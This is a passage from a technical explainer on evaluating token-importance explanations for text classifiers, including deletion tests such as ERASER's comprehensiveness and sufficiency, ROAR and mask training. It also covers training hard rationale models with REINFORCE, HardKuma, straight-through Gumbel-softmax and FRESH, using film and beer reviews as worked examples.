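The paper claims state-of-the-art agreement with human rationales, and its method agrees with them more than the other post-hoc methods tested. But the comparison leaves out specialized hard models, so it can't show that mask optimization matches them. Some of the agreement comes from the method's preference for phrases, which people also tend to mark when they annotate. Without $\Omega_\sigma$, span overlap falls from 0.163 to 0.091, while comprehensiveness rises slightly to 0.535. The method's faithfulness is good but not the best. Shapley sampling clearly beats it on both measures, and two other methods each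 narrowly beat it on one.

The search usually takes hundreds of forward passes and gradient calculations, which is two to three minutes for a long text with BERT. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) instead trains a second network to output continuous masks for a frozen classifier, so a new text needs no search of its own. Neither kind of mask guarantees that low-scoring tokens had no effect on the prediction, because the classifier still reads the whole text.

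### Large language models

When a large language model is the classifier, it typically outputs a label word such as "Negative", and the scores explain the log-probability of that word. The same methods apply, but each pass takes far more compute than with BERT.

Gradient × input remains practical because it needs only one backward pass. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output backwards through the network by fixed rules, is also practical. According to *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), a modified form of gradient × input can compute it in a single backward pass. Integrated gradients is possible but slower. Huang and Chan used it on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, running them on a single 48 GB graphics card. They took 16 steps, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues suggest, to keep the scores reasonably stable without running out of memory.

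A newer method, *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), runs the model once on the real text and once with the chosen tokens masked, then makes one backward pass that replaces ordinary gradients with the average slope between the two runs. As with integrated gradients, the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs, but DeltaTrace doesn't need the many steps in between. For "not bad", its rule for products also gives 1 and 0. On Qwen3-8B, it had the best results of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks in a deletion test. In a separate timing comparison, it took about 11 seconds for 16 examples. The tasks involved retrieval and reasoning, not ordinary text classification, so its advantage in classification is still uncertain.

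Attention scores are more useful when each head has a learned weight. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove random parts of 2,000 training texts, record how the model's output changes, and learn one coefficient per head to predict these changes. Training takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new text then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, and the scores are about as good as those from a separate linear model fitted to many altered copies of that text. The training is worthwhile for a service that explains thousands of outputs from the same model, but not for one that explains a few dozen.

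Film reviews may be harder than these results suggest. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared methods on Llama-3.1-8B and found that all the established ones did much worse on reviews, where the sentiment is spread over many tokens, than on factual questions. Its own method did better. Huang and Chan describe a negative review in which several methods picked out "positive" or words near it, while the telling phrase was "very little positive".

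Methods that use gradients or attention require access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models don't normally give. That leaves LIME and occlusion, which work best if the provider returns probabilities as well as the label. Scoring sentences instead of tokens keeps the number of forward passes manageable. For a document of 40 sentences, occlusion needs 40 passes to score every sentence but might need a thousand to score every token.

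## Test whether token scores are faithful

Token scores lack the guarantee that a hard model provides, so anyone who relies on them has to test them on the classifier they are supposed to explain. The usual tests delete words and run the classifier again. If the high-scoring words determined the label, the classifier should become much less confident in it when those words are deleted, and stay about as confident when only those words are left.

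### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues turned these two expectations into measures. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the classifier gives its predicted label $j$ for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the rationale. Both measure a fall in probability. A large fall is good for comprehensiveness but bad for sufficiency, so a more sufficient rationale confusingly has a lower sufficiency score.

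For the film review, suppose the top-scoring words are "acting is superb" (the probabilities are fictional):

| Input | Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | the plot is thin but the acting is superb | 0.90 |
| Rationale removed | the plot is thin but the | 0.35 |
| Rationale only | acting is superb | 0.94 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.94 = −0.04. The negative sufficiency is harmless here, since it only means the classifier is slightly more confident without "thin". A negative comprehensiveness would be a bad sign, because the classifier would be more confident after losing the words that supposedly explain its label.

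Both scores depend on how many words the rationale contains. If it contained the whole review, sufficiency would be zero, which looks good but explains nothing. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also average over several lengths. They remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and calculate

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\Big(m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\Big)$$

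where $|\mathcal{B}|$ is the number of lengths, here five, and $r_k$ contains the tokens removed at step $k$. The average is known as the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Sufficiency has an equivalent version that keeps the top tokens instead of removing them.

Suppose the five drops for a longer review are 0.02, 0.06, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.55, which add up to 1.08. The formula divides this by six, because the sum also includes step zero, where nothing has been removed and the drop is zero. The averaged comprehensiveness is therefore 0.18. Dividing by five would give 0.22, so two programs can report different scores for the same explanation. Averaged scores also look low compared with scores for a single length. Here the average is 0.18, although one of the drops is 0.55.

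### ERASER's results

DeYoung and colleagues compared three scoring methods on the same classifier for each dataset. As a baseline, they also gave the tokens random scores and averaged the results over ten runs. These are the averaged comprehensiveness scores:

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies (film reviews) | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
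| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI (logical relation of two sentences) | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

LIME has the highest score on six of the seven datasets. Attention is clearly better than random only on the film reviews. On e-SNLI, attention scores 0.105 and random words score 0.081, so attention's score there is little evidence of faithfulness.

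LIME also has the best sufficiency on six datasets. On the film reviews, all three methods score between 0.093 and 0.112, far better than the 0.330 for random words. On e-SNLI, attention gets 0.583, which is worse than the 0.487 for random words.

LIME's lead probably doesn't come entirely from greater faithfulness, because LIME computes its scores by removing words, much as the tests do. A gradient could be accurate for tiny changes to the input and still poorly predict the effect of deleting a word.

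### Hard models and the deletion tests

ERASER has no such scores for hard models, because DeYoung and colleagues considered them faithful by design.

This exemption is fair for the predictor, because the tests would measure little. The predictor already receives only the rationale, so sufficiency would always be zero. Comprehensiveness would only show how the predictor reacts to a row of blanks. Rerunning the selector on the remaining text doesn't solve the problem. Without "acting is superb", the selector might choose "plot is thin" and the output might become "negative", but this would only show that the review contains evidence for both labels.

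Hard models need their own tests, because exempting the whole model ignores the selector. The classifier sees only the rationale, so sufficiency would be zero even if the selector chose a single full stop.

### Deletion makes strange texts

No one would write the review "The plot is thin but the", and a classifier trained on complete reviews has seen nothing like it in training. When the probability falls to 0.35, the cause could be that "superb" is missing or that the remaining text is so unusual. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data.

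*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large this effect can be with an image classifier. The classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on normal photographs to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with a constant value. New models trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed for the label, but the original model couldn't use it.

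Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, don't think this settles the matter. They argue that, for one particular trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the drop. They object instead that the size of the drop depends on things that people don't expect an explanation to reflect.

They imagine a BERT model that learns to label single words as positive or negative. To score a word, the test replaces it with the mask token, a placeholder, and compares the two outputs. But the mask token never appeared in the sentiment training, so the model's output for it depends largely on the starting weights and training settings. Suppose the model gives "superb" a probability of 0.95 and the mask token 0.50. The importance of "superb" is the difference, 0.45. If another training run gave the mask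 token 0.90, the importance would be 0.05, even though both models give "superb" the same probability.

This objection is stronger than the original one because it applies even to someone who cares about only one model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point as a formal condition, that a masking test is valid only if the model saw masked contexts during training. Ordinary classifiers don't meet this condition.

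How words are removed also matters. Hase and colleagues removed random words from texts in five ways and recorded how much accuracy BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, lost. The two best ways were replacing the word with the mask token and blocking the model's attention to it. Replacing the word's embedding with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token. Cutting words out of the text was also worse in some comparisons, by up to 4.72 points.

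### Retraining on masked data

Hooker and colleagues' answer is to retrain. Their method, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), works as follows:

1. Score the features (pixels or words) of every training and test example.
2. Replace the highest-scoring share of them, such as 10% or 50%, with a neutral value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training examples and measure its accuracy on the altered test examples.
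4. Do the same with randomly chosen features and compare.

If the scores are good, removing the highest-scoring features should lower accuracy faster than removing random ones. To check this method, Hooker and colleagues made artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and removed the useless ones first, which is the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, so a completely wrong ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone. On real photographs, basic methods such as gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random.

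Text is often redundant, which causes a problem for ROAR. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." A classifier might rely only on "great", and a faithful method would then give "great" the top score. But after "great" is removed, a retrained classifier can learn to use "really liked", so accuracy stays high and the faithful method appears to fail. Their Recursive ROAR recalculates the scores after each round of removal, so that "liked" can get the top score and be removed next.

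They tested four scoring methods on eight datasets and found no overall winner. They measured how far accuracy fell below the random curve, as a percentage of the largest possible gap. With RoBERTa on film reviews, integrated gradients scored 35.1% and plain gradients 25.4%. On a set of artificial story puzzles, the order reversed, with plain gradients at 34.0% and integrated gradients at −27.9%, though the margins of error were wide. They tested attention in an older type of network instead of RoBERTa, and it was among the best methods on most datasets. ERASER's poor result for attention may therefore not hold for every model.

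ROAR has serious limits:

- **It tests a different model.** The retrained networks have the same architecture as the original but different weights. Madsen and colleagues accept that their results describe the architecture, so ROAR can't tell a bank whether the explanations from its own classifier are faithful.
- **Masking can reveal the label.** If a method removes "bad" from negative reviews because it supports that label, any "bad" that remains is a sign of a positive review. The new model can learn this, which makes the method look less faithful than it is.
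- **It takes a lot of computation.** Every scoring method needs new models for every share of removed words, and the researchers have to score the whole dataset. This is impractical for most large language models.

Image experiments also suggest that ROAR scores can improve without the importance maps becoming more faithful. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished importance maps without using the model or the data. This can't add information about the model, yet it often raised the maps' ROAR scores. They traced the effect to a bias in ROAR toward blurry masks. It is unclear whether text has an equivalent, but masking whole phrases instead of scattered words might be one.

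### Training with random masks

Hase and colleagues prefer to include masked texts in the model's original training. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. They can then test the trained model directly, without retraining it. Accuracy on normal texts fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets, and accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points.

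The faithfulness scores changed far more. On BoolQ, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.52 for ordinary BERT models and 0.36 for the mask-trained ones. Even the best score from a large random sample of explanations fell from 0.56 to 0.32. High scores are easier to get from an ordinary model because some odd combination of missing words will usually push its probability close to zero or one. A good part of the ordinary model's score therefore came from how its predictions shifted on strange texts.

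Hase and colleagues think it is reasonable to search directly for the words with the best scores when the model is mask-trained. Their search starts from ten random selections, tries small changes and keeps those that help. It was the only method that consistently beat random sampling with the same amount of computation, usually 1,000 passes per explanation. LIME, which did best in ERASER, did worse than random sampling on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

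Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, also include masking in training. They tested nine scoring methods on the resulting models and found that the methods that use masking became consistently more faithful. This supports the idea that strange inputs distort the explanations as well as the tests.

Mask training is the better of the two replies for someone still building a classifier. It doesn't help with a classifier already in use, because it produces a new model. Hase and colleagues also can't guarantee that it removes all influence of the starting weights. And since each masked copy keeps the original label, "the plot is" could be labeled a positive review in training. The model has to guess from such fragments, and the test then uses its guesses as the reference point.

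### Better scores without better explanations

Even perfect explanations can get different scores on different models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with two models that simply add up four weighted inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. In such a model the weights are the true importance scores. Removing the inputs one at a time, most important first, gives these total drops:

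| | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Second model | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The second model scores higher only because it relies on fewer inputs. Real classifiers differ even more. On one dataset, the highest possible score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be excellent or poor depending on the model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared models in this way.

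They propose to rescale each score by the lowest and highest that any ordering of the words could achieve:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

Both toy models then get a 1 for comprehensiveness. Trying every order is feasible only for texts of about a dozen words, so longer ones require an approximate search. Rescaling changed which language models appeared most faithful, sometimes radically, but the shortened texts are still just as strange.

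Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that someone could also raise the scores on purpose. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it. They trained a second BERT model to recognize whether an input was a complete text, a rationale on its own, or a text with its rationale removed. They then put this detector in front of an existing classifier:

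- For a complete text, the classifier runs as usual, so its predictions and explanations stay the same.
- For a rationale alone, the program sets the probability of the label to 1.
- For a text without its rationale, it sets that probability to 0.

In the running example, the full review would still get 0.90, but the three highlighted words alone would get 1 and the review without them would get 0. Comprehensiveness would rise from 0.55 to 0.90 and sufficiency would improve from −0.04 to −0.10, even though the highlighted words would be the same.

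The trick worked almost as well in practice, although the detector made some mistakes. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention scores rose from 0.18 to 0.89, and that of randomly chosen words from 0.01 to 0.65. Random words thus scored higher than LIME did on the unmodified classifier, at 0.38. Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on average, because the classifier was already confident when it had only the rationale. (Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so higher is better in their tables.)

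A developer is unlikely to build such a detector by accident, but training a model to do well on these two measures could produce something similar, because the scores depend on how the model treats texts that no user would submit. The experiment casts less doubt on comparisons of several scoring methods on one unmodified classifier, since the trick changes the classifier and leaves the explanations unchanged. Hsia and colleagues also raised the scores of EVAL-X, which judges rationales with a separate model trained on randomly masked texts.

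### Tests on large language models

Researchers still use the two ERASER measures for large language models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), for example, uses their averaged form to study how removing attention layers affects faithfulness. Other recent work has found that the results can depend heavily on how the test removes words.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares each rationale with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the rationale beats, so 50% is no better than chance. *ICE* runs the test twice, once deleting the words outside the rationale and once replacing them with words from other texts, excluding words that suggest a label. In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a probability of 0.78 for "positive", and the rationale is "gorgeous" and "seductive". The probability is 0.72 and the win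 rate is 92% when the other words are deleted, compared with 0.61 and 68% when they are replaced.

Across seven models with up to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets, the gap was sometimes much larger. For attention scores from a Llama 3.2 model on e-SNLI, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher rate. For a Qwen 2.5 model on e-SNLI, both rates were about 77%, which is much better evidence of faithfulness than a single high score. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both rates.

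In the deletion test, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and scoring method had a win rate below 50%. Several were close enough to 50% to count as ties, but 14 of the 18 used gradient scores. In some of the bad cases, the gradient method gave its top score to words like "a" and ignored "gorgeous".

Comparing with random selections matters even more when a score is used to decide pass or fail. In a separate experiment on models' written reasoning steps, Basu and Chakraborty compared two tests: comprehensiveness above 0.5, and a win rate of at least 55% against random selections. The tests gave different results in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those only the comprehensiveness test was passed. Removing almost anything lowered the output, so random selections scored highly too. ERASER reported random baselines, but later users of its measures can easily leave them out.

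Softer forms of deletion have their own bias. Huang and Chan found that keeping each word with a probability equal to its score favours methods with high average scores, because more of the text survives. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 for sufficiency (higher is better in this version), while integrated gradients kept 18 and got 0.089. To correct this, they raise every score to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. Even then, the methods tended to beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. Either the models need a lot of context or the methods rank the top words badly, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

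When a model writes more than a label, each word it generates becomes part of the input for the next one. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to 120 questions and found that the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total importance, while the question received 25%. If a classifier writes a sentence of reasoning before "positive", the highest scores may therefore fall on that sentence instead of the review. To test what the review contributed, Nguyen would alter only the review, keep the generated words fixed, and measure the probability of the original answer, because letting the model write a new answer would test something else.

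A model may also be able to answer correctly without the text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes the supposedly important sentences from a prompt, has the model regenerate its output, and checks whether the new text still supports the original statement. It often does, because the model fills the gap with what it learned in training. The same problem may arise in sentiment classification. If a review names a well-known film, the model could label the review correctly from the title alone, and a faithful explanation would then get a low comprehensiveness score.

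Using real examples instead of edited ones avoids strange texts. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies models' written explanations of their own answers, searches the dataset for examples that differ from the original in only a few features, then tests whether the explanation helps to predict the model's answers to them. This method suits data with a fixed list of features, such as a patient's age and test results. It would be hard to use with film reviews, since a dataset is unlikely to contain two reviews that differ only in the word "superb".

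## Train a selector and a predictor

Deletion tests are unreliable partly because ordinary classifiers are trained only on complete texts. The predictor in a hard rationale model is trained on incomplete texts from the start, so it largely avoids this problem. The selector is harder to train. Most datasets label each text but don't mark which words matter, so the selector has to learn from the labels alone.

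Dai and Goebel call this a "chicken and egg" problem. The selector needs a competent predictor to learn which words are useful, and the predictor needs sensible selections to become competent, but training starts with neither.

### Why the choice has no gradient

Neural networks learn by making small changes to their weights in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a selector gives "superb" a score of 0.60 and keeps every word that scores above 0.5. A small change to the weights might raise the score to 0.61, but the mask would stay the same, and so would the predictor's input, output and error. The gradient is therefore zero, so it can't be used to work out whether the selector should score "superb" higher or lower.

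Trying every mask isn't feasible either. A text of 20 tokens has 1,048,576 possible masks. The beer reviews that Lei and colleagues used average about 145 words, and a review of that length has roughly 4 × 10⁴³ masks.

### Learning from sampled masks

Lei and colleagues have the selector output a probability for each word and then draw the mask $z$ at random from those probabilities. Every mask has a cost:

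$$C(z) = \lVert \hat{y}(z,x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the squared error between the true rating $y$ and the rating $\hat{y}$ that the predictor gives after reading only the selected words. The second term counts the selected words. The third counts how often the mask switches between zero and one, so it penalizes scattered selections. The researchers choose the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

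For the film review, the mask 000000111 ("acting is superb") has three selected words and one switch. The mask 010000101 ("plot", "acting", "superb") also has three selected words but five switches. In the main beer experiments, $\lambda_1$ was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, and $\lambda_2$ was twice as large. With $\lambda_1$ at 0.0003, the penalties would be 0.0015 for the first mask and 0.0039 for the second. Both are large enough to matter compared with the average squared error of a good full-text model on the beer ratings, which was 0.0087.

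The aim of training is to minimize the expected cost, which is the average cost over all masks, weighted by how likely the selector is to draw them. The cost of any single mask has no useful gradient for the selector, but the probability of drawing that mask does. Let $p_\theta(z|x)$ be this probability, where $\theta$ stands for the selector's weights. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[C(z)] = \sum_z C(z)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(z|x)$$

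$$= \sum_z p_\theta(z|x)\, C(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z|x) = \mathbb{E}\big[C(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z|x)\big]$$

The last expression is an average over masks, so a program can estimate it by drawing a few masks, multiplying each mask's cost by the gradient of the mask's log-probability, and averaging the results. This method, called REINFORCE, comes from reinforcement learning. The predictor doesn't need it, because once the program has drawn a mask, it can compute the predictor's gradient by ordinary backpropagation.

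The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose the selector keeps the word "superb" with probability 0.5, and the loss is 0.2 with the word and 0.3 without it. The true gradient with respect to the probability is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so training should raise the probability. But a single draw gives an estimate of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 if the word is kept or 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6 if it is dropped. These average −0.1, but the half of draws that keep the word push its probability down.

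In this example, first subtracting the average cost of 0.25 from both costs would give −0.1 every time. Lei and colleagues mention techniques that reduce the variance as a possible improvement. Such techniques help less with a long text, because a mask has only one cost for all its choices. If a mask of 20 words has a low cost, the program can't determine which of the 20 lowered it.

### The beer reviews

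The main experiment used reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, whose users rate a beer's look, smell, palate and taste separately. A user who likes one aspect usually likes the others, and the ratings have an average correlation of 63.5%. This could confuse a model meant to find the words about one aspect, so Lei and colleagues chose reviews with less correlated ratings, which left about 80,000 to 90,000 for each aspect. They dropped taste because its ratings were still too strongly correlated with the overall rating.

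About 1,000 other reviews had annotations showing which aspect each sentence covers. Precision is the share of selected words that fall in a sentence about the right aspect. The models selected 13–14% of the words for look, or about 20 words in an average review, and 7% for smell and palate.

| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention weights | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
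| Selector, each word chosen separately | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Selector, each choice depends on earlier ones | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

This result is impressive because the selector had no access to the sentence annotations during training. But the measure is lenient. The annotations don't indicate which words in a sentence express the reviewer's opinion, so even a selected "the" counts as correct if it is in a sentence about the beer's look. A selector with high precision has found the right part of the review, but it might still have missed the words that matter most.

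### Masks that have gradients

Later researchers tried to avoid the noise of REINFORCE, mainly by separating the randomness from the selector. The program first draws a random number that doesn't depend on the selector's weights, then turns it into a mask value using a formula that depends on those weights. A small change to the weights changes the mask value slightly, so ordinary backpropagation can use the predictor's error to train the selector.

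**Stretching and clipping.** The difficulty is that a smooth formula usually gives values such as 0.03 and almost never exactly zero. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, solved this with a distribution they call HardKuma. For each word, the selector outputs two numbers, $a$ and $b$, that set the shape of a distribution between 0 and 1. The program then takes three steps:

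$$k = \big(1-(1-u)^{1/b}\big)^{1/a}, \qquad t = -0.1 + 1.2\,k, \qquad h = \min(1, \max(0, t))$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The second step stretches the range so that it runs from −0.1 to 1.1. The third turns everything below zero into exactly 0 and everything above one into exactly 1.

With $a = b = 0.5$, for example, a draw of $u = 0.1$ gives $t = -0.06$, which is clipped to a mask value of 0. A draw of 0.5 gives a mask value of 0.575, and a draw of 0.9 gives $t = 1.08$, which is clipped to 1. Over many draws, about 16% of the values are exactly 0, 21% are exactly 1, and the rest lie in between. The selector learns from the values in between, since the clipped values have no gradient.

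The method also makes the length of the selection easier to control. The probability that a word gets exactly 0 has a simple formula, so the program can calculate the expected number of selected words without drawing masks. Bastings and colleagues set a target, such as 13% of the text, and the program adjusts the weight of the length penalty until the selector meets that target. With Lei and colleagues' method, the researcher has to find a suitable $\lambda_1$ by trial and error.

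On the beer reviews, HardKuma selected 13% of the words for look, 7% for smell and 7% for palate, with precisions of 98.1%, 96.8% and 89.8%. The REINFORCE model, which Bastings and colleagues rebuilt for the comparison, reached 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5%.

HardKuma doesn't always produce a strictly hard mask, even after training. For each word, the trained model picks the most likely of three outcomes: 0, 1 or a fraction in between. Words with a value of exactly 0 can't reach the predictor, so it receives no words from outside the highlight as long as the highlight includes every word with a value above 0. But the fractions come from a selector that read the whole text, and they can carry more information to the predictor than zeros and ones would. Rounding them to 0 or 1 would remove this extra information but might reduce accuracy.

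**Rounding with a substitute gradient.** Many recent hard models use a different method, the straight-through Gumbel-softmax, which Dai and Goebel describe step by step. The selector gives each token two scores, $Z_1$ for keeping it and $Z_0$ for dropping it. The program adds random noise $G$ to both and calculates

$$S = \frac{e^{(Z_1+G_1)/\tau}}{e^{(Z_0+G_0)/\tau} + e^{(Z_1+G_1)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. It then rounds $S$ to 0 or 1. The predictor receives the rounded value, but when the program calculates gradients, it treats the rounding as if it had not happened.

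Suppose the scores for "superb" are 1.0 for keeping and 0 for dropping, and the noise adds 0.3 and 0.8, for totals of 1.3 and 0.8. At a temperature of 5, $S$ is 0.52, and at a temperature of 0.1 it is 0.99. Both round to 1, so the predictor receives "superb" either way. A high temperature gives steadier gradients, while a low one brings $S$ closer to the value the predictor received. Dai and Goebel therefore start at 5 and gradually lower the temperature to 0.1.

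This mask is always exactly zero or one, so it suits the guarantee better than HardKuma does. However, its gradient is biased because it is computed for the soft value rather than the rounded one. The REINFORCE gradient is right on average but can be far off in any single step. Bastings and colleagues deliberately chose an unbiased method, but much of the later work has accepted the bias to make training simpler.

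For small networks, Dai and Goebel also add a teacher, a larger hard rationale model that they have already trained. The smaller selector learns to match the teacher's selection probabilities for each token, so it gets feedback on every token as well as on the final label. This made the small models significantly more accurate, but the teacher still has to be trained without such help.

### Selecting everything or nothing

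The most obvious failure is a selector that keeps the whole text or none of it. Keeping everything gives the predictor all the information, and as Bastings and colleagues point out, only the length penalty prevents this. The model then becomes an ordinary classifier. The selector may instead learn to keep nothing early in training, when the predictor can't yet use any words and each one only adds to the penalty. The predictor then has nothing to learn from, so the model may never improve.

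The penalty for scattered selections can make this worse. It is lowest when the mask is all zeros or all ones, because only those two masks never switch between zero and one. Brinner and Zarrieß found that increasing this penalty to get longer phrases quickly led to one of these two masks. The strong penalty outweighs the weak signal the selector gets from the predictor's errors.

Jain and colleagues ran 20 searches for good penalty weights for the REINFORCE model on each dataset. Many runs never reached the desired length and ended up selecting the entire document or no tokens at all. HardKuma, which is supposed to meet a length target automatically, also tended to collapse in their experiments. They had rebuilt both models with BERT and trained only its top two layers. They acknowledge that blanking out embeddings may work badly under these conditions, so their results may be unfair to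 HardKuma.

A normal classification score can hide the collapse. DeYoung and colleagues trained the REINFORCE model on the seven ERASER datasets without human rationales. On five of them, its word overlap with the human rationales was 0.000, and they attributed two of those five results to degenerate training. On FEVER, the claim-checking dataset, the model still scored 0.718 for classification, almost the same as the 0.719 scored by a version that had learned from human rationales and had an overlap of 0.234.

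The length penalty itself can discourage the selector from choosing nothing or everything. The original version only pushes the length down. Jain and colleagues apply it only above a chosen length, which removes the pressure to select nothing. Dai and Goebel instead penalize the squared difference between the selected length and a target. For a 256-token review with a target of 10%, the squared difference is about 655 for an empty selection and 53,084 for the full text, before multiplying by the penalty weight. This penalizes both heavily, but it only controls the number of words, so the selector can still choose the wrong ones.

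Even with good penalty weights, results can depend on the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and random draws. Jain and colleagues trained the REINFORCE model with five seeds on short film-review sentences. When it selected a single span, its F1 score, a measure of classification performance, averaged 0.71 but ranged from 0.49, about as good as guessing, to 0.83. A single run could therefore make the method look much better than it is on average.

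The selected words can vary just as much. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, the standard model's overlap with human rationales for the smell of beer averaged 65.8 out of 100 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 10.4. For the look of beer, the standard deviation was only 2.1. A developer should train with several seeds and record the classification score and the share of words selected for each. If two seeds give equally accurate models that highlight different words, each highlight may correctly show what its own predictor used, but neither is the only reason for the label.

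### FRESH

Jain and colleagues avoid the problem by not training the selector and predictor together. Their method, FRESH, has three stages:

1. **Train a full-text model.** This is an ordinary classifier. Once it works, a scoring method such as attention or gradients gives every token in the dataset an importance score.
2. **Turn the scores into snippets.** A simple rule keeps the highest-scoring tokens or the best continuous span. The length is the average length of the human rationales, rounded to the nearest 10% of the text, or 20% for datasets without human rationales.
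3. **Train a new predictor on the snippets.** It starts from a fresh copy of BERT and learns from pairs of snippets and labels. It never receives the rest of the text, in training or in use.

Each stage is ordinary supervised learning. No gradient has to pass through the mask, and there are no penalty weights to balance.

The scores in the first stage don't need to be faithful because FRESH doesn't use them to explain the first model. Suppose the first model relied on "but" because it had learned that praise often follows that word, while its attention weights were highest on "acting is superb". The highlight would be wrong as an explanation of the first model. But the user receives the prediction of the second model, whose only input was "acting is superb".

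If the scores were bad and favoured "the plot is", the new predictor would have to guess the label from those three words, and its accuracy would suffer. A poor selection in FRESH therefore tends to lower accuracy on test data. This is an advantage over using the same scores as a post-hoc explanation, where an unfaithful heatmap can look fine indefinitely. But accuracy won't reveal a poor selection if the first model's scores reveal the label in some other way, for example through a learned code.

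FRESH's results also varied less than the REINFORCE model's on the short film-review sentences. FRESH with attention scores and a single span ranged from 0.80 to 0.82 over five seeds, while the REINFORCE model ranged from 0.49 to 0.83. FRESH varied more on the clinical-trial dataset, from 0.59 to 0.73. Training separate models takes some extra computation, but far less than 20 searches for the right penalty weights.

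The simple rule in the second stage works about as well as the more elaborate methods Jain and colleagues tried. Training a separate selector to imitate the rule's choices didn't improve the results. Sharing one word budget across the whole dataset, so that some texts could keep more words than others, performed about the same overall, and sometimes slightly worse when the snippet had to be a single span.

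FRESH is simpler than joint training, but its first model chooses words that were useful with the whole text available, and the new predictor's errors can't change that choice. If the predictor can use "superb" only when "acting" is beside it, joint training could in principle learn from those errors to select both words, but FRESH could not.

### Selectors trained on human annotations

If people have marked the relevant passages, the selector can learn from them directly. DeYoung and colleagues tested such pipelines on ERASER. In the simplest one, the selector takes one sentence at a time and learns to predict whether annotators marked it as part of the rationale. It is trained on the marked sentences and on randomly chosen unmarked ones. The predictor is a separate network that receives only the rationale as input. A stronger version uses BERT for both parts.

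The selector and predictor are trained separately, so neither REINFORCE nor a relaxation is necessary. The guarantee is the same as for any other hard model, because the predictor receives only the selected sentences. But the predictor is trained on passages that people marked and then used on passages that the selector picks, so its training doesn't include the selector's mistakes.

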